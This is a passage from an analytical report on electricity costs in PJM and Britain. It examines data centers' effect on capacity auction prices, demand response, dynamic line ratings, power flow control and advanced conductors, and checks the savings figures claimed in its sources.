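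Households don't pay all of the added cost that the monitor attributes to data centers. Data centers pay part of it themselves, and PJM notes that customers with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price at all. The monitor's counterfactual also assumes that suppliers would have acted the same way without data centers. Without data centers, prices would have stayed low for longer and some owners would probably have closed old plants. In the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2025/26 analysis, the monitor acknowledges that other demand would still have grown, but more slowly.

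Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put more of the blame on PJM. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the reconstructed model, so it has something to gain from the criticism. Both estimates could still be right. When capacity is this tight, either a smaller requirement or fewer data centers would lower the same price, so the two costs overlap and adding them would count some of the money twice.

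The monitor wants data centers out of the main auction. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive (*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026) that data centers should contract for their own generation, and that PJM should hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the costs of their growth. Bowring says PJM's current rules make the pledge impossible to keep.

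The dispute now extends to the next auction, for 2029/30, which PJM has scheduled for 9 December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported that state advocates and the monitor wanted PJM to wait until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. PJM's board refused. Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC to order a delay, according to *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026). PJM's lawyers answered that data centers are no more uncertain than other things PJM has to forecast, and the board's chair warned that leaving them out could make the grid less reliable. The chair's concern is reasonable if the data centers get built, because PJM would then have to serve them without having bought the capacity to do so.

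### From megawatt-days to a household bill

Suppose a household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year and draws 2.5 kilowatts when regional demand peaks. For 2028/29, PJM secured about 0.9 kilowatts of accredited capacity for each kilowatt of forecast peak, so this household needs 2.25 kilowatts of it:

$325 ÷ 1,000 × 2.25 kilowatts × 365 days = $267 a year

$267 ÷ 10,800 kilowatt-hours = 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour

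At the 2024/25 price, the same calculation gives $24 a year, or 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A factory that runs steadily day and night would pay less per kilowatt-hour than the household, because it uses more electricity for each kilowatt it draws at the peak.

Monitoring Analytics puts the average capacity cost across all PJM customers at 1.96 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from 0.64 cents a year earlier. This increase is broadly consistent with Berkeley Lab's estimate of 1.5 cents over two years. Monitoring Analytics attributes 1.1 cents of the 2026 cost to data centers.

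The cost of energy rose more than the cost of capacity over the same period, by 2.3 cents, partly because of a very expensive January. The 1.1-cent estimate leaves out whatever data centers added to energy and transmission costs. These wholesale costs reach household bills at different times depending on the state and the supplier.

### Two ways for demand response to lower the price

One way to lower capacity prices is to sell demand response into the auction. PJM accredits the promised cut in electricity use and ranks the offer by price alongside those from power plants. If the offer is cheap, it displaces the most expensive ones.

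The other way is to lower the forecast. If customers reliably use less at the peak, PJM needs less capacity and the demand curve moves to the left. PJM's formal version of this is price-responsive demand, in which a supplier commits its customers to use less when the energy price is high. PJM counted only 106.5 megawatts of it for 2027/28 and received no offers for 2028/29. Removing doubtful projects from the forecast has the same effect on the auction, and Utility Dive reported that PJM expected stricter vetting of large loads to help lower its forecast.

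An invented example shows what either route is worth. Suppose the market clears at 140 gigawatts and $300 per megawatt-day. Supply is steep, so each additional gigawatt costs $240 more than the one before. Demand slopes more gently, and the price PJM will pay falls by $60 for each additional gigawatt. The effect of one more gigawatt of cheap supply is:

price change = (supply slope × demand slope) ÷ (supply slope + demand slope)

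With these slopes, that is 240 × 60 ÷ 300, or $48.

| Case | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought (gigawatts) | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300 | 140.0 | $15.33 billion |
| One gigawatt of demand response offered as supply | $252 | 140.8 | $12.95 billion |
| Requirement lowered by one gigawatt | $252 | 139.8 | $12.86 billion |
| One gigawatt offered, but supply slope only $10 | $291 | 140.1 | $14.91 billion |

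In the second row, customers pay $92 million for the demand response and save about $2.4 billion, because the lower price applies to everything PJM buys. Lowering the requirement saves another $92 million, since customers no longer pay for the cut through the auction (though a utility may be paying for it through its own program). The savings depend heavily on the supply curve. In the last row, many plants are available at a slightly higher price, so an extra gigawatt makes little difference. The same arithmetic works in reverse, so a data center that adds a gigawatt to the peak can cost other customers billions of dollars.

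The example leaves out the price cap, which matters a great deal at the moment. If someone had offered one more gigawatt of accredited demand response in July 2026, the shortage would have shrunk from 6.8 gigawatts to 5.8, but the price would have stayed at the $325 cap. Customers would have paid $119 million more for a more reliable grid. A demand forecast one gigawatt lower would not have changed the bill, because PJM would still have bought everything on offer at the cap.

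It would take a lot of demand response to bring the price below the cap, probably more than enough to close PJM's whole capacity shortfall. In the auction for 2026/27, PJM missed its target by only about 210 megawatts, as Utility Dive reported, yet the simulated price without the cap was $389. The Columbia commentary's case for quick relief from demand response is therefore weaker in PJM than the high capacity price makes it look, at least while the cap holds. Without a cap, the same demand response could be worth far more. The monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $3.2 billion in its first auction and $9.9 billion in the second.

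### How much demand response PJM has

Demand response is only about 5 percent of the capacity PJM has secured for 2028/29. The table compares the megawatts that customers offered to cut with the credit PJM gave them.

| Delivery year | Megawatts offered | Credit per megawatt | Accredited megawatts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 9,321 | 1.09 | 7,993 |
| 2025/26 | 8,010 | 0.76 | 6,065 |
| 2026/27 | 8,020 | 0.69 | 5,531 |
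| 2027/28 | 7,938 | 0.92 | 7,299 |
| 2028/29 | 7,714 | 0.91 | 7,017 |

Until 2024/25, PJM counted a promised cut in demand as more than its size, because lower demand also reduces the reserve PJM has to hold. PJM now rates demand response much as it rates power plants, by how much it should help in the riskiest hours. The recovery in accepted megawatts in 2027/28 came entirely from a more generous rating, since customers offered slightly less than the year before.

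The amount of demand response on offer fell by 17 percent between 2024/25 and 2028/29, even though the price rose elevenfold. PJM has accepted every offer of demand response in the last three auctions, so there are no unused offers left. At the current rating, filling July's shortfall would take about 7,500 megawatts of new commitments, roughly doubling what PJM has now. Perhaps the payments are still too small to interest companies that lose money whenever they stop working, or too unpredictable from year to year.

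The rating is also a forecast of performance, not a record of it. Monitoring Analytics' monthly accounts imply that in the bills for September and October 2025, customers received almost $60 million for emergency cuts. Such payments totaled about $2 million in the first half of 2026. PJM has evidently called on some of these customers, but one can't tell from the payments how much of the promised reduction they delivered. By comparison, at the July price, providers will earn about $830 million for being available in 2028/29, whether or not PJM calls on them.

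### Google's virtual power plant and the question of new capacity

If existing programs aren't growing, data center companies could pay to recruit new participants. In *What Google’s virtual power plant in PJM says about the race*, Trabish (2026) reported in October on such an arrangement between Google and Voltus. Voltus signs up electricity users who can turn equipment down or run batteries when the grid is short of power, and sells their combined effect as capacity.

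Voltus's chief executive, Dana Guernsey, calls the arrangement "bring your own new capacity" and compares it to the power purchase agreements behind many wind and solar farms. In those agreements, a company promises to buy a project's output for years, and the developer borrows against that promise to build it. Here, Google pays, and Voltus finds participants who cut their demand so that Google's data centers can keep running. This avoids a major obstacle identified at the Columbia roundtables, which is that cloud companies are reluctant to interrupt their own computing.

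Whether the capacity is new depends on who signs up. A factory that already sells demand response to PJM and moves to Google's contract adds nothing, because PJM was already counting on its megawatts. A home battery that would otherwise have sat idle at the peak does add capacity, as does a business that joins only because a long contract offers steadier income than a yearly auction. Buyers of renewable power have faced the same question for years about wind farms that would have been built without them.

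Offsetting a new data center also takes a large amount of demand response. A data center that adds 100 megawatts to the forecast peak raises PJM's requirement by 94 accredited megawatts, and at demand response's current rating, offsetting that would take 103 megawatts of promised cuts. Those cuts would cover only the peak, so power plants would still have to supply the electricity the data center uses during the rest of the year.

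There is little evidence so far that the market is ready for small devices. In the July auction, PJM for the first time let combinations of small local generators and demand response compete as "distributed energy resources", but none were offered. They may be more economical than that result suggests. Canary Media's *Virtual power plants can help avoid overbuilt grid* reported on a study that found that paying households to reduce strain on the grid costs less than building power lines and plants to serve data centers. It is also easier to stop paying households than to undo a power plant if the demand never arrives.

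Even a contract that brings in entirely new capacity would only cancel out the data center's own effect on the auction. Existing customers would avoid a further price increase but would keep paying for the earlier shortage.

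## Dynamic line ratings at PPL Electric and National Grid

Dynamic line rating (DLR) can reduce what PJM customers pay for congestion, while demand response can reduce what they pay for capacity. The Columbia commentary's examples of DLR are PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility within PJM, and National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales.

### Why a power line has a limit

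Current heats a wire because the metal resists it. A hot wire expands and sags toward the trees, roads and other wires below, and too much heat weakens the metal over time. Engineers therefore set a maximum operating temperature for each line. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024) explains that a line's thermal rating is the most current it can carry without exceeding that temperature.

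At a steady temperature, a wire loses heat as fast as it gains it:

current² × resistance + solar heating = air cooling + radiation

Solving for the current at the maximum temperature gives the rating:

maximum current = √((air cooling + radiation − solar heating) ÷ resistance)

The heat terms are in watts per meter of wire. Air cooling is usually the largest term. It increases with wind speed and with the temperature difference between the wire and the air. Wind blowing across a line cools it much more than wind blowing along it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes formulas for each term in its standard 738.

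As an illustration, take a steel-cored aluminum wire 28 millimeters thick, with a limit of 100°C and a resistance of 0.000094 ohms per meter at that temperature. The standard's formulas give roughly these results in full sun, with any wind blowing straight across the line:

| Weather | Air cooling | Radiation | Solar heating | Maximum current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40°C, no wind | 42 | 39 | 22 | 790 |
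| 40°C, light breeze (0.6 meters per second) | 81 | 39 | 22 | 1,020 |
| 40°C, wind of 3 meters per second | 200 | 39 | 22 | 1,520 |
| 10°C, light breeze | 122 | 52 | 22 | 1,270 |
| 10°C, wind of 3 meters per second | 303 | 52 | 22 | 1,880 |

The same wire can carry more than twice as much power on the cool, windy day as on the hot, still one. At 230 kilovolts, its capacity is about 750 megawatts on the cool day and about 315 on the hot one.

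### Static, ambient-adjusted and dynamic ratings

A static rating is fixed for the year or the season, based on conservative weather assumptions. For the wire in the example, a utility might assume 40°C and a light breeze and never allow more than 1,020 amperes.

An ambient-adjusted rating changes at least hourly with the forecast air temperature and leaves out solar heating at night. It assumes a light breeze, so on a 10°C day it would allow 1,270 amperes regardless of the actual wind. A dynamic rating also accounts for wind, cloud or the measured condition of the wire, such as its sag, and could be any number in the table, including the lowest.

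*Utility Perspectives on Making Grid-Enhancing Technologies Work* (Okullo, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain over a static rating at 5 to 10 percent for ambient-adjusted ratings and 10 to 40 percent for dynamic ratings in favorable weather. FERC already requires American utilities to adopt ambient-adjusted ratings, so it is more useful to compare dynamic ratings with those. Many published results use the static rating as the baseline, which makes the gain look bigger.

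Dynamic ratings also depend on forecasts, because grid operators schedule most power plants a day ahead. Wind is harder to predict than temperature, so utilities have to subtract a margin for error from the rating. FERC warns that this margin could make dynamic ratings impractical where the weather is especially hard to forecast, even on a badly congested line.

### How PPL put sensors on three lines

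PPL chose three 230-kilovolt circuits, two side by side between Susquehanna and Harwood and one between Juniata and Cumberland. *Dynamic Line Ratings Operations Integration* (Lehmann, Rosenberger and Elko, 2022), a paper by three PPL engineers, gives a forecast of $23.5 million in congestion on these lines in 2025. The engineers had considered two conventional fixes. New wires would have taken two to three years, cost $0.5 million a mile and added 34 percent to capacity. A full rebuild would have taken three to five years, cost $2 million to $3 million a mile and added 106 percent. They expected sensors to add 10 to 30 percent for under $1 million in total, without taking the lines out of service.

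*Dynamic Line Rating Installation on Three PPL Circuits* (Alexander, Skumanich and Robinson, 2021) describes how crews mounted 18 sensors in December 2020, mostly from a helicopter while the lines were live. Each sensor took 5 to 10 minutes. The crews needed a sensor wherever a line turned by more than 15 degrees, because wind that blows across one stretch may blow along the next, cooling it less. The least-cooled stretch sets the limit for the whole line.

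PPL did not start using the ratings in its operations until 6 October 2022, 22 months later. In the meantime it moved the software from the supplier's cloud to its own servers, worked through the industry's security and reliability standards, and agreed on procedures with PJM. The hardware took months instead of years, as is commonly claimed for GETs, but the project as a whole did not. Later lines should take less time because PPL now has the software and procedures. It planned to add five more lines by the end of 2024.

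The sensors measure the wire's vibration and current, among other things, and software from the supplier, Ampacimon, turns the readings into a rating. PPL's control system compares that rating with the limits of the switches, circuit breakers and other equipment on the line and uses the lowest. PJM receives the result for real-time operations, along with forecasts for the next 24 to 48 hours. If two or more sensors stop reporting, the software switches to a simpler rating based on air temperature. If the whole system fails, PPL uses its table of ambient-adjusted ratings.

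How much capacity this adds depends on whether it is measured against a line's normal or emergency rating. The normal rating is for continuous use, and the higher emergency rating is for a limited time, for instance after another line fails. Operators must leave room for such failures, so the emergency rating often restricts everyday flows too. Before the launch, Quier and Alexander (2021), in *Dynamic Line Rating*, reported simulated gains on the Susquehanna–Harwood lines of 25 to 29 percent over the normal static rating, but only 7 to 10 percent over the emergency one. PPL later told FERC that, based on 2022 data, its actual gains over ambient-adjusted ratings were about 17 percent for normal ratings and 8.5 to 16.5 percent for emergency ratings.

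### How much PPL saved

The commentary's figure of over $50 million comes from the earlier Columbia white paper, *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency through Grid Enhancement Solutions* (Arent, Heath and Kaufman, 2026). It says PPL reported cuts in congestion of up to 65 percent on monitored lines and savings of over $50 million, but gives no period or baseline for either number. The source it cites is a set of comments that PPL filed with FERC in February 2024. FERC's summary of those comments has different numbers, and other accounts differ again:

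| Account | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Arent and colleagues | Over $50 million; up to 65% | Congestion, with no period or baseline |
| FERC | From $66 million to $1.6 million | Congestion on Juniata–Cumberland, winter 2021–22 against winter 2022–23 |
| FERC | From $12 million a year to zero | Congestion on the two Susquehanna–Harwood lines, with summer 2022 as the baseline |
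| Okullo and colleagues | $64 million | Congestion savings in one year |

Ampacimon's own account, *The first U.S. electric utility to integrate dynamic line ratings*, also gives a figure of $50 million, but for rebuilding costs that PPL avoided. Ampacimon separately claims more than $23 million in congestion savings on a single line. The $64 million is probably for Juniata–Cumberland alone, because it matches the drop there between the two winters. That drop was 98 percent, so the 65 percent must measure something else.

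All of these numbers come from PPL or its supplier, and FERC repeated PPL's without checking them independently. A bigger problem is that they compare two winters, and congestion costs also depend on fuel prices, weather and which plants and lines are out of service. The $66 million on one line in the first winter was almost three times the annual forecast for all three lines, so that winter was probably exceptional and some of the fall would have happened anyway. The project still looks like a bargain, because it cost about $1 million and would have saved about six times that even if the sensors caused only a tenth of the $64 million drop.

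The Juniata–Cumberland savings should not, however, be counted as recurring every year, because PPL applied to replace the wires on that line two weeks after the dynamic ratings went live. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Letter of Notification of PPL Electric Utilities Corporation* (2023) approved the $9 million project, which PPL expected to finish in October 2023. PJM had already selected it in February 2022 to remove all the congestion forecast for the line. The sensors there were useful mainly for the year or so before the new wires were due. On the Susquehanna–Harwood lines, the sensors look more like a substitute for construction, since PPL spent less than $500,000 on them and estimated that new wires would cost $12 million.

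### National Grid's savings in Britain

National Grid announced in June 2025 that it had put sensors on nine circuits with more than 275 kilometers of wire. The circuits cross a part of the network that often lacks enough capacity for power flowing from north to south. When that happens, the system operator pays generators, often wind farms, to stop producing, and consumers bear the cost.

National Grid said the sensors had the "potential" to save the £20 million a year cited in the Columbia commentary. Arent and colleagues say the company reported the figure to regulators, but they cite a press release. National Grid is also an investor in LineVision, which supplied the sensors.

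In spring 2026, National Grid reported that all its dynamic ratings had saved £21 million between 2021 and 2026. The nine circuits were in use for only about the last year of that period, so the total is not directly comparable with the promised amount, which was about five times as large. Before the nine circuits came into use, National Grid had a trial on one circuit, which it expected to save £1.4 million a year. Most of the £21 million therefore probably came from the nine circuits, which would put their savings fairly close to the forecast. National Grid has not published a breakdown of the £21 million or explained how it calculated the figure.

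The same announcement covers another 585 kilometers, with savings of up to £50 million over five years, or up to £10 million a year from twice the length of line. Savings per kilometer are lower partly because some of the sensors won't be in place until 2028. National Grid may also have started with the lines where extra capacity was worth the most. If so, multiplying the results of the first few projects would overestimate national savings.

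### Elia's longer record in Belgium

Elia, Belgium's grid operator, has used dynamic ratings for longer. Selker (2026) cites a 2012 deployment there that added more than 20 percent to capacity 90 percent of the time. Ampacimon, which supplied both Elia and PPL, reports an average gain of about 30 percent over static ratings for more than 90 percent of the time. According to FERC, Elia has used dynamic ratings on 33 lines, from 70 to 380 kilovolts.

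Elia's experience is better evidence that dynamic line ratings improve reliability than that they save money. Elia's representative Victor le Maire told a FERC workshop in 2021 that lines with dynamic ratings were more reliable than others and that Elia knew more about them than about any other lines in its grid. According to Ampacimon, Elia wanted forecasts two days ahead to suit the Belgian power market, whereas PJM schedules one day ahead.

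FERC's notice describes several American projects that used the stricter baseline:

| Deployment | Baseline | Average gain in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Elia, Belgium | Static | About 30%, according to Ampacimon |
| National Grid, Britain | Static | 8% |
| PPL, three lines | Ambient-adjusted | 17% for normal ratings |
| Oncor, Texas, eight lines | Ambient-adjusted | 6–14% |
| National Grid, Massachusetts, one line | Ambient-adjusted | 16%, leaving out times when the dynamic rating was lower |

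The British figure of 8 percent is a useful check on the 30 or 40 percent that suppliers and advocates often mention, but even 8 percent can be worth a lot if it comes when the line is full. Arent and colleagues acknowledge that there are few independent evaluations of these technologies.

### Hot, still days

Dynamic ratings add the least when the air is hot and still, which is often when demand peaks because of air conditioning. In the example, the wire's limit with no wind is 790 amperes, so a dynamic rating would be 22 percent below the static one. On the Massachusetts line, dynamic ratings were lower than ambient-adjusted ones 22 percent of the time in summer and 27 percent in winter, because the actual wind was weaker than the wind speed used in the older method.

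A lower rating is useful because, as the research organization WRI points out, reducing the current in extreme heat makes a line less likely to sag into vegetation and start a fire. But a lower rating doesn't help a region that is short of power on a hot afternoon. Dynamic ratings are therefore better for cutting congestion costs over a year than for reducing the capacity PJM has to buy for its riskiest hours. A data center can't count on them either, unless it can cut its use when the rating falls.

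Supporters can fairly point out that static summer ratings can leave a lot of capacity unused. Selker cites deployments in three states in 2021 where dynamic ratings exceeded static ones by 26 to 36 percent in summer and 9 to 33 percent in winter, though these figures don't isolate the hottest afternoons.

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, the dynamic ratings on PPL's lines were higher than the ambient-adjusted ones. PJM told FERC that without the extra capacity, it would have had to change which power plants were running to keep the grid reliable, and that this would have been very difficult during the storm.

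### Limits that sensors can't raise

Heat is one of several limits on how much power a line can carry. Too much power can also cause voltage to drop or make the system unstable, and these voltage and stability limits usually don't change with the weather. Okullo and colleagues note that they can matter more on long or high-voltage lines. Equipment at the ends of a line can also limit it. In PPL's simulations, a cooler wire sometimes made no difference because the substation could not handle more current.

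Utilities can avoid some of these problems by studying a line before they buy sensors and replacing only its weakest parts. AES Ohio estimated that dynamic ratings plus new wire on selected stretches of one 69-kilovolt line would cost $390,000 and take a year, compared with $1.63 million and two years to replace all the wire.

Raising one line's limit can also move the bottleneck to the next line. In the example of the city and its distant wind farm, raising the line's limit from 400 to 500 megawatts saves $4,000 an hour. But if another line on the same route can carry only 430 megawatts, the saving is $1,200. A utility can try to avoid this by using dynamic ratings on several lines that share the flow, as National Grid has done, although each added line raises the cost. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, told FERC that it paid $50,000 per sensor plus $17,500 for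 installation.

Sensors don't make worn-out equipment last longer, either. In a 2023 case about two other PPL lines, Pennsylvania's consumer advocate suggested dynamic ratings as part of an alternative to rebuilding them. PPL Electric Utilities' *Reply Brief* (2023) answered that the problem was rust in all 46 steel towers, which more accurate ratings could not fix. PPL had a financial interest in rebuilding the lines, but the advocate agreed that the towers were no longer fit for use.

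## Power flow control and advanced conductors

Sensors can raise a line's limit, but they don't change what share of the power flows through it. Where several lines connect the same places, one can be full while another has plenty of room. Of the other two grid technologies in the Columbia commentary, advanced power flow control shifts power to the emptier line, and advanced conductors replace the full line's wire with wire that can carry more power.

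### Why parallel lines fill unevenly

Alternating current creates a changing magnetic field around a wire, and that field opposes the current. Engineers call this opposition reactance. A longer line has more of it, and on high-voltage lines it is much larger than the resistance that heats the wire. The power a line carries is roughly:

power = (voltage at one end × voltage at the other × sine of the angle between them) ÷ reactance

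The angle measures how far the voltage at one end of a line leads the voltage at the other in phase. Two lines between the same places have the same voltages and angle, so the line with half the reactance carries twice the power, regardless of how much spare capacity it has.

Suppose each of two lines can safely carry 180 megawatts, and the second has twice the reactance of the first. The first line is full when the second is carrying only 90 megawatts. Together they can deliver 270 megawatts, although their limits add up to 360. Adding reactance to the first line pushes power onto the second:

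| Reactance of first line (second line = 2) | First line (megawatts) | Second line (megawatts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| 1.5 | 180 | 135 | 315 |
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| 2.5 | 144 | 180 | 324 |

In the last row, the correction is too large, so the second line becomes the bottleneck. On a real network, the best setting changes with the weather and which power plants are running, so an adjustable device is worth more than a fixed one.

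Utilities have long used phase-shifting transformers, which alter the angle in the formula. Newer devices, such as SmartValve from the American company Smart Wires, use power electronics to add a small voltage to the line, timed to have the same effect as raising or lowering the line's reactance.

The example leaves out the need to prepare for failures. If one of only two lines fails, the other has to carry all the power. Unless the lines can briefly run above their normal limits, a cautious operator would therefore send no more than 180 megawatts, however evenly the lines shared it. Power flow control is more useful where there are three or more routes.

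### National Grid's forecast of £390 million

Northern England has several such routes, which carry Scottish wind power south. According to National Grid's *Working smarter to get to net zero*, some circuits reach their maximum while others stay well below it as renewable output changes with the weather. After an innovation project in 2019, the company put SmartValves on five circuits at three substations: Harker in Carlisle, Penwortham in Preston and Saltholme near Middlesbrough. It expected 500 megawatts of extra capacity in each area. Expanding two of the installations in 2022/23 added another 500 megawatts, for a total of 2 gigawatts, according to Smart Wires' *National Grid* (2024).

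The Columbia papers describe the savings as already achieved. Arent and colleagues write that the devices "saved customers £390 million over seven years", and Millican and colleagues repeat this. But National Grid wrote that about £390 million "is estimated to be saved" over seven years, in an announcement that Smart Wires (2024) dates to 2 May 2024. Even if the seven years began with the 2019 innovation project, they would have run until 2026, so the total must have been at least partly a forecast.

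The £390 million figure also combines two kinds of saving, lower constraint costs (the payments to generators when the network is full) and avoided spending on new infrastructure, without a breakdown. Avoided spending is harder to verify because it depends on what National Grid would otherwise have built, and some of that construction may only be postponed. Neither company's announcement gives the cost of the devices, so the net gain is unclear.

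The 2-gigawatt figure may overstate the gain. Smart Wires lists three "boundaries" that the devices support, which are places where planners measure how much power can cross the network. These boundaries lie one behind another on the way south, so power from Scotland may have to cross all three. Adding up the gains at each can therefore count the same electricity more than once. The commentary's comparison with the needs of two million homes is probably too generous.

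Britain can measure savings after the fact through an incentive scheme that rewards transmission companies for working with the system operator to reduce constraint costs. SSEN Transmission, which owns the network in northern Scotland, reported savings of £296 million for 2025–26 from measures in Aberdeenshire, and the system operator confirmed the amount. National Grid's *RIIO-T2 Our Performance 2024/25* (2025) reports £50 million of "actual" savings under the same scheme. That is close to the £56 million a year implied by the forecast for the SmartValves, but the company doesn't attribute the £50 million to them, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

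National Grid's later plans suggest that the technology works but that good sites are limited or slow to develop. In the same performance report, the company removed six "power control technology" schemes from its forecast. It had delayed four and decided that it no longer needed the other two. But its *RIIO-T3 Business Plan* (2024) includes five new power flow control installations on four major north–south routes. The company is also developing software to coordinate the devices, because each one changes the flows that the others manage.

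### Topology optimization

A grid operator can also redirect power by switching lines in or out. Removing a line can let the others deliver more. Suppose the two lines in the example now have equal reactance and can together carry 360 megawatts. A third, smaller line joins the same places, with half the reactance of each of the others and a limit of 60 megawatts. It takes half the power, so it is full when the total reaches only 120 megawatts. Opening the circuit breakers on the small line lets the other two carry their full 360 megawatts.

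Operators have always done some of this switching by hand. Topology optimization uses software to search combinations of open and closed breakers for one that safely relieves congestion. The operator still has to check that the network could survive another failure, since every line switched out leaves one fewer path. Arent and colleagues say topology optimization needs no new infrastructure and typically takes only months to implement, so it is odd that the June commentary leaves it out.

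The white paper's main example is the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. MISO recently began letting market participants use software to find grid reconfigurations and submit them for approval. One developer of the software says that a single reconfiguration saved over $57 million in congestion-related costs. The white paper gives no period or baseline for that number, and the developer has an obvious interest in it. MISO's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, is a more disinterested supporter and has recommended that MISO use the software to look for opportunities automatically instead of relying on proposals that utilities prepare by hand.

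If the $57 million is right, it is a large return for changing some switches, but only about half a percent of national congestion costs in 2024. One good reconfiguration also doesn't show how many others are available.

### How advanced conductors carry more current

Most high-voltage lines use aluminum strands around a steel core. The aluminum carries nearly all the current, and the steel supports the wire's weight. An advanced conductor has a core of carbon fiber or another composite, which is lighter and stronger than steel, so the core can be thinner. This leaves room for more aluminum in a wire of the same diameter.

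The extra aluminum lowers the resistance. Chojkiewicz, Paliwal and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating transmission capacity expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way*, assume that the new wire has three-quarters of the old wire's resistance and can carry twice the current. Lower resistance explains only a small part of that. At the same temperature and with the same cooling, a quarter less resistance allows about 15 percent more current. Heating rises with the square of the current, so doubling it produces three times as much heat even with the lower resistance:

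2² × 0.75 = 3

To shed that heat, the wire has to run much hotter, and a steel-cored wire would sag too far. A small change in length has a surprisingly large effect on sag:

sag = √(3 × span × extra length ÷ 8)

A wire that sags 8 meters between towers 300 meters apart is about 57 centimeters longer than the straight distance between them. Warming by 80°C lengthens a steel core by about 28 centimeters and a typical carbon composite core by about 4. If the core determines the wire's length and changes in tension are small enough to ignore, the steel-cored wire then sags about 9.8 meters and the composite one 8.3. The steel-cored wire's extra 1.5 meters of sag could leave dangerously little clearance beneath it.

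Running a wire hotter to carry more current increases losses. At the old current, the new wire loses a quarter less electricity than the old one. At twice that current, it loses three times as much as the old wire did, or 50 percent more per megawatt-hour delivered. Advanced conductors therefore reduce losses on a lightly loaded line but increase them on a line that runs near its new limit.

Advanced conductors cost two to four times as much as conventional ones. But Chojkiewicz and colleagues estimate that reconductoring costs less than half as much as building a new line of the same length, because the utility doesn't have to buy land or build towers.

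Arent and colleagues cite two American projects, one by Southern California Edison in California and one by American Electric Power in Texas. According to the manufacturer, CTC Global, the California project raised capacity by more than 40 percent and the Texas project nearly doubled it. The Texas project appears to be the 240-mile one in the Lower Rio Grande Valley that the Niskanen Center's *Transmission is the problem reconductoring is part of the solution* describes. The utility finished it in 2016, months early and millions of dollars under budget. Neither project has a measured saving for customers.

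The white paper groups advanced conductors under "small scale pilots", which understates how widely they are used. Utilities around the world have installed more than 90,000 miles of them, and the Dutch and Belgian grid operators plan to put them on most of their main high-voltage lines by 2035. U.S. utilities have mostly treated them as a specialty product for long spans such as river crossings.

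Like sensors, advanced conductors help only where heat limits how much power a line can carry. Chojkiewicz and colleagues estimate that reconductoring can double the capacity of lines up to about 50 miles long, which make up 98 percent of American line segments, though those over 30 miles may also need equipment to support the voltage. Raising the capacity of longer lines requires new substations along the route.

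The benefit also depends on which line gets the new wire. A new wire of the same diameter has almost the same reactance, so it won't change how the power divides. In the original two-line example, doubling the first line's limit would raise the total from 270 megawatts to 540, when both lines would be at their limits. Doubling the second line's limit instead would leave the total at 270.

### Where the $180 billion comes from

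Millican and colleagues attribute $180 billion in savings by 2050 to "strategic deployment of GETs across the United States". The figure comes from a study by Chojkiewicz and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Most of the study's researchers work at the University of California, Berkeley, and the others at GridLab. It isn't a Berkeley Lab study, though the similar name could lead to another mistaken attribution.

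The researchers discuss GETs separately from advanced conductors. They list power flow controllers, dynamic line ratings and demand-side measures, and say that what these can add is "typically limited and temporary" because it depends on operating conditions. The model includes none of these measures. The commentary counts advanced conductors as GETs, so its sentence is defensible under that definition, but a reader would naturally think that the $180 billion includes sensors and SmartValves.

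Arent is an author of both Columbia papers, and the March white paper correctly says the savings could follow "if advanced conductors were strategically deployed". The commentary's wording is so similar that it is probably a shortened version of that sentence, with the conductors accidentally left out.

The researchers estimated the cost of reconductoring each of about 53,000 American transmission lines, then entered those costs into ReEDS, a model from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory that divides the contiguous United States into 134 zones joined by about 300 paths. ReEDS calculates the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and transmission that can meet demand, in two-year steps. For each path, the researchers included two options for adding capacity: reconductoring, up to double the existing capacity, and building new lines.

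The researchers modeled four scenarios, with and without reconductoring and with and without limits on transmission growth. The limits held new lines to 1,400 gigawatt-miles a year, the average for 2010 to 2021. (A gigawatt-mile is one gigawatt of capacity over one mile.) Under those limits, the model added almost four times as much capacity between zones by 2035 with reconductoring as without it. Part of that difference comes from the setup, because the national limit applied to new lines and only some reconductoring had a limit of its own. But reconductoring also made up 66 percent of the added capacity when new lines were unlimited, so its low cost matters too.

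Total generation and transmission costs fell by 3 to 4 percent, or $85 billion by 2035 and $180 billion by 2050. Most of the savings came from power plants. More transmission gave the modeled grid access to cheaper wind and solar power. Without it, the grid relied more on gas plants with carbon capture, an expensive technology that isn't yet available at scale.

The $180 billion savings estimate depends heavily on assumptions about power plants. The researchers assumed that the 2022 clean energy tax credits would stay in place, that all coal plants would close by 2035, and that nobody would build new gas plants beyond those already under construction. They also assumed high demand from electric cars and heating. The ban on ordinary new gas plants probably raises the estimate, because it forces the model to choose between distant renewable power and costly alternatives. Losing the tax credits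 makes some of that renewable power more expensive. Demand from data centers could push the savings back up by making transmission more valuable. Nobody has rerun the national model with all of these changes, so the $180 billion is best read as an estimate of what advanced conductors would save under policies the United States is no longer pursuing.

The $180 billion in savings by 2050 may not come from better wire alone. The companion policy report, 2035 Report (2024), attributes the savings to reconductoring "along with a robust build-out of new transmission". Utility Dive reported in 2024 that the modeling measured them against business as usual. If that is the right comparison, some of the savings depend on new lines, which are slow to build and which reconductoring was supposed to make less urgent.

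### ClearPath's study of Texas

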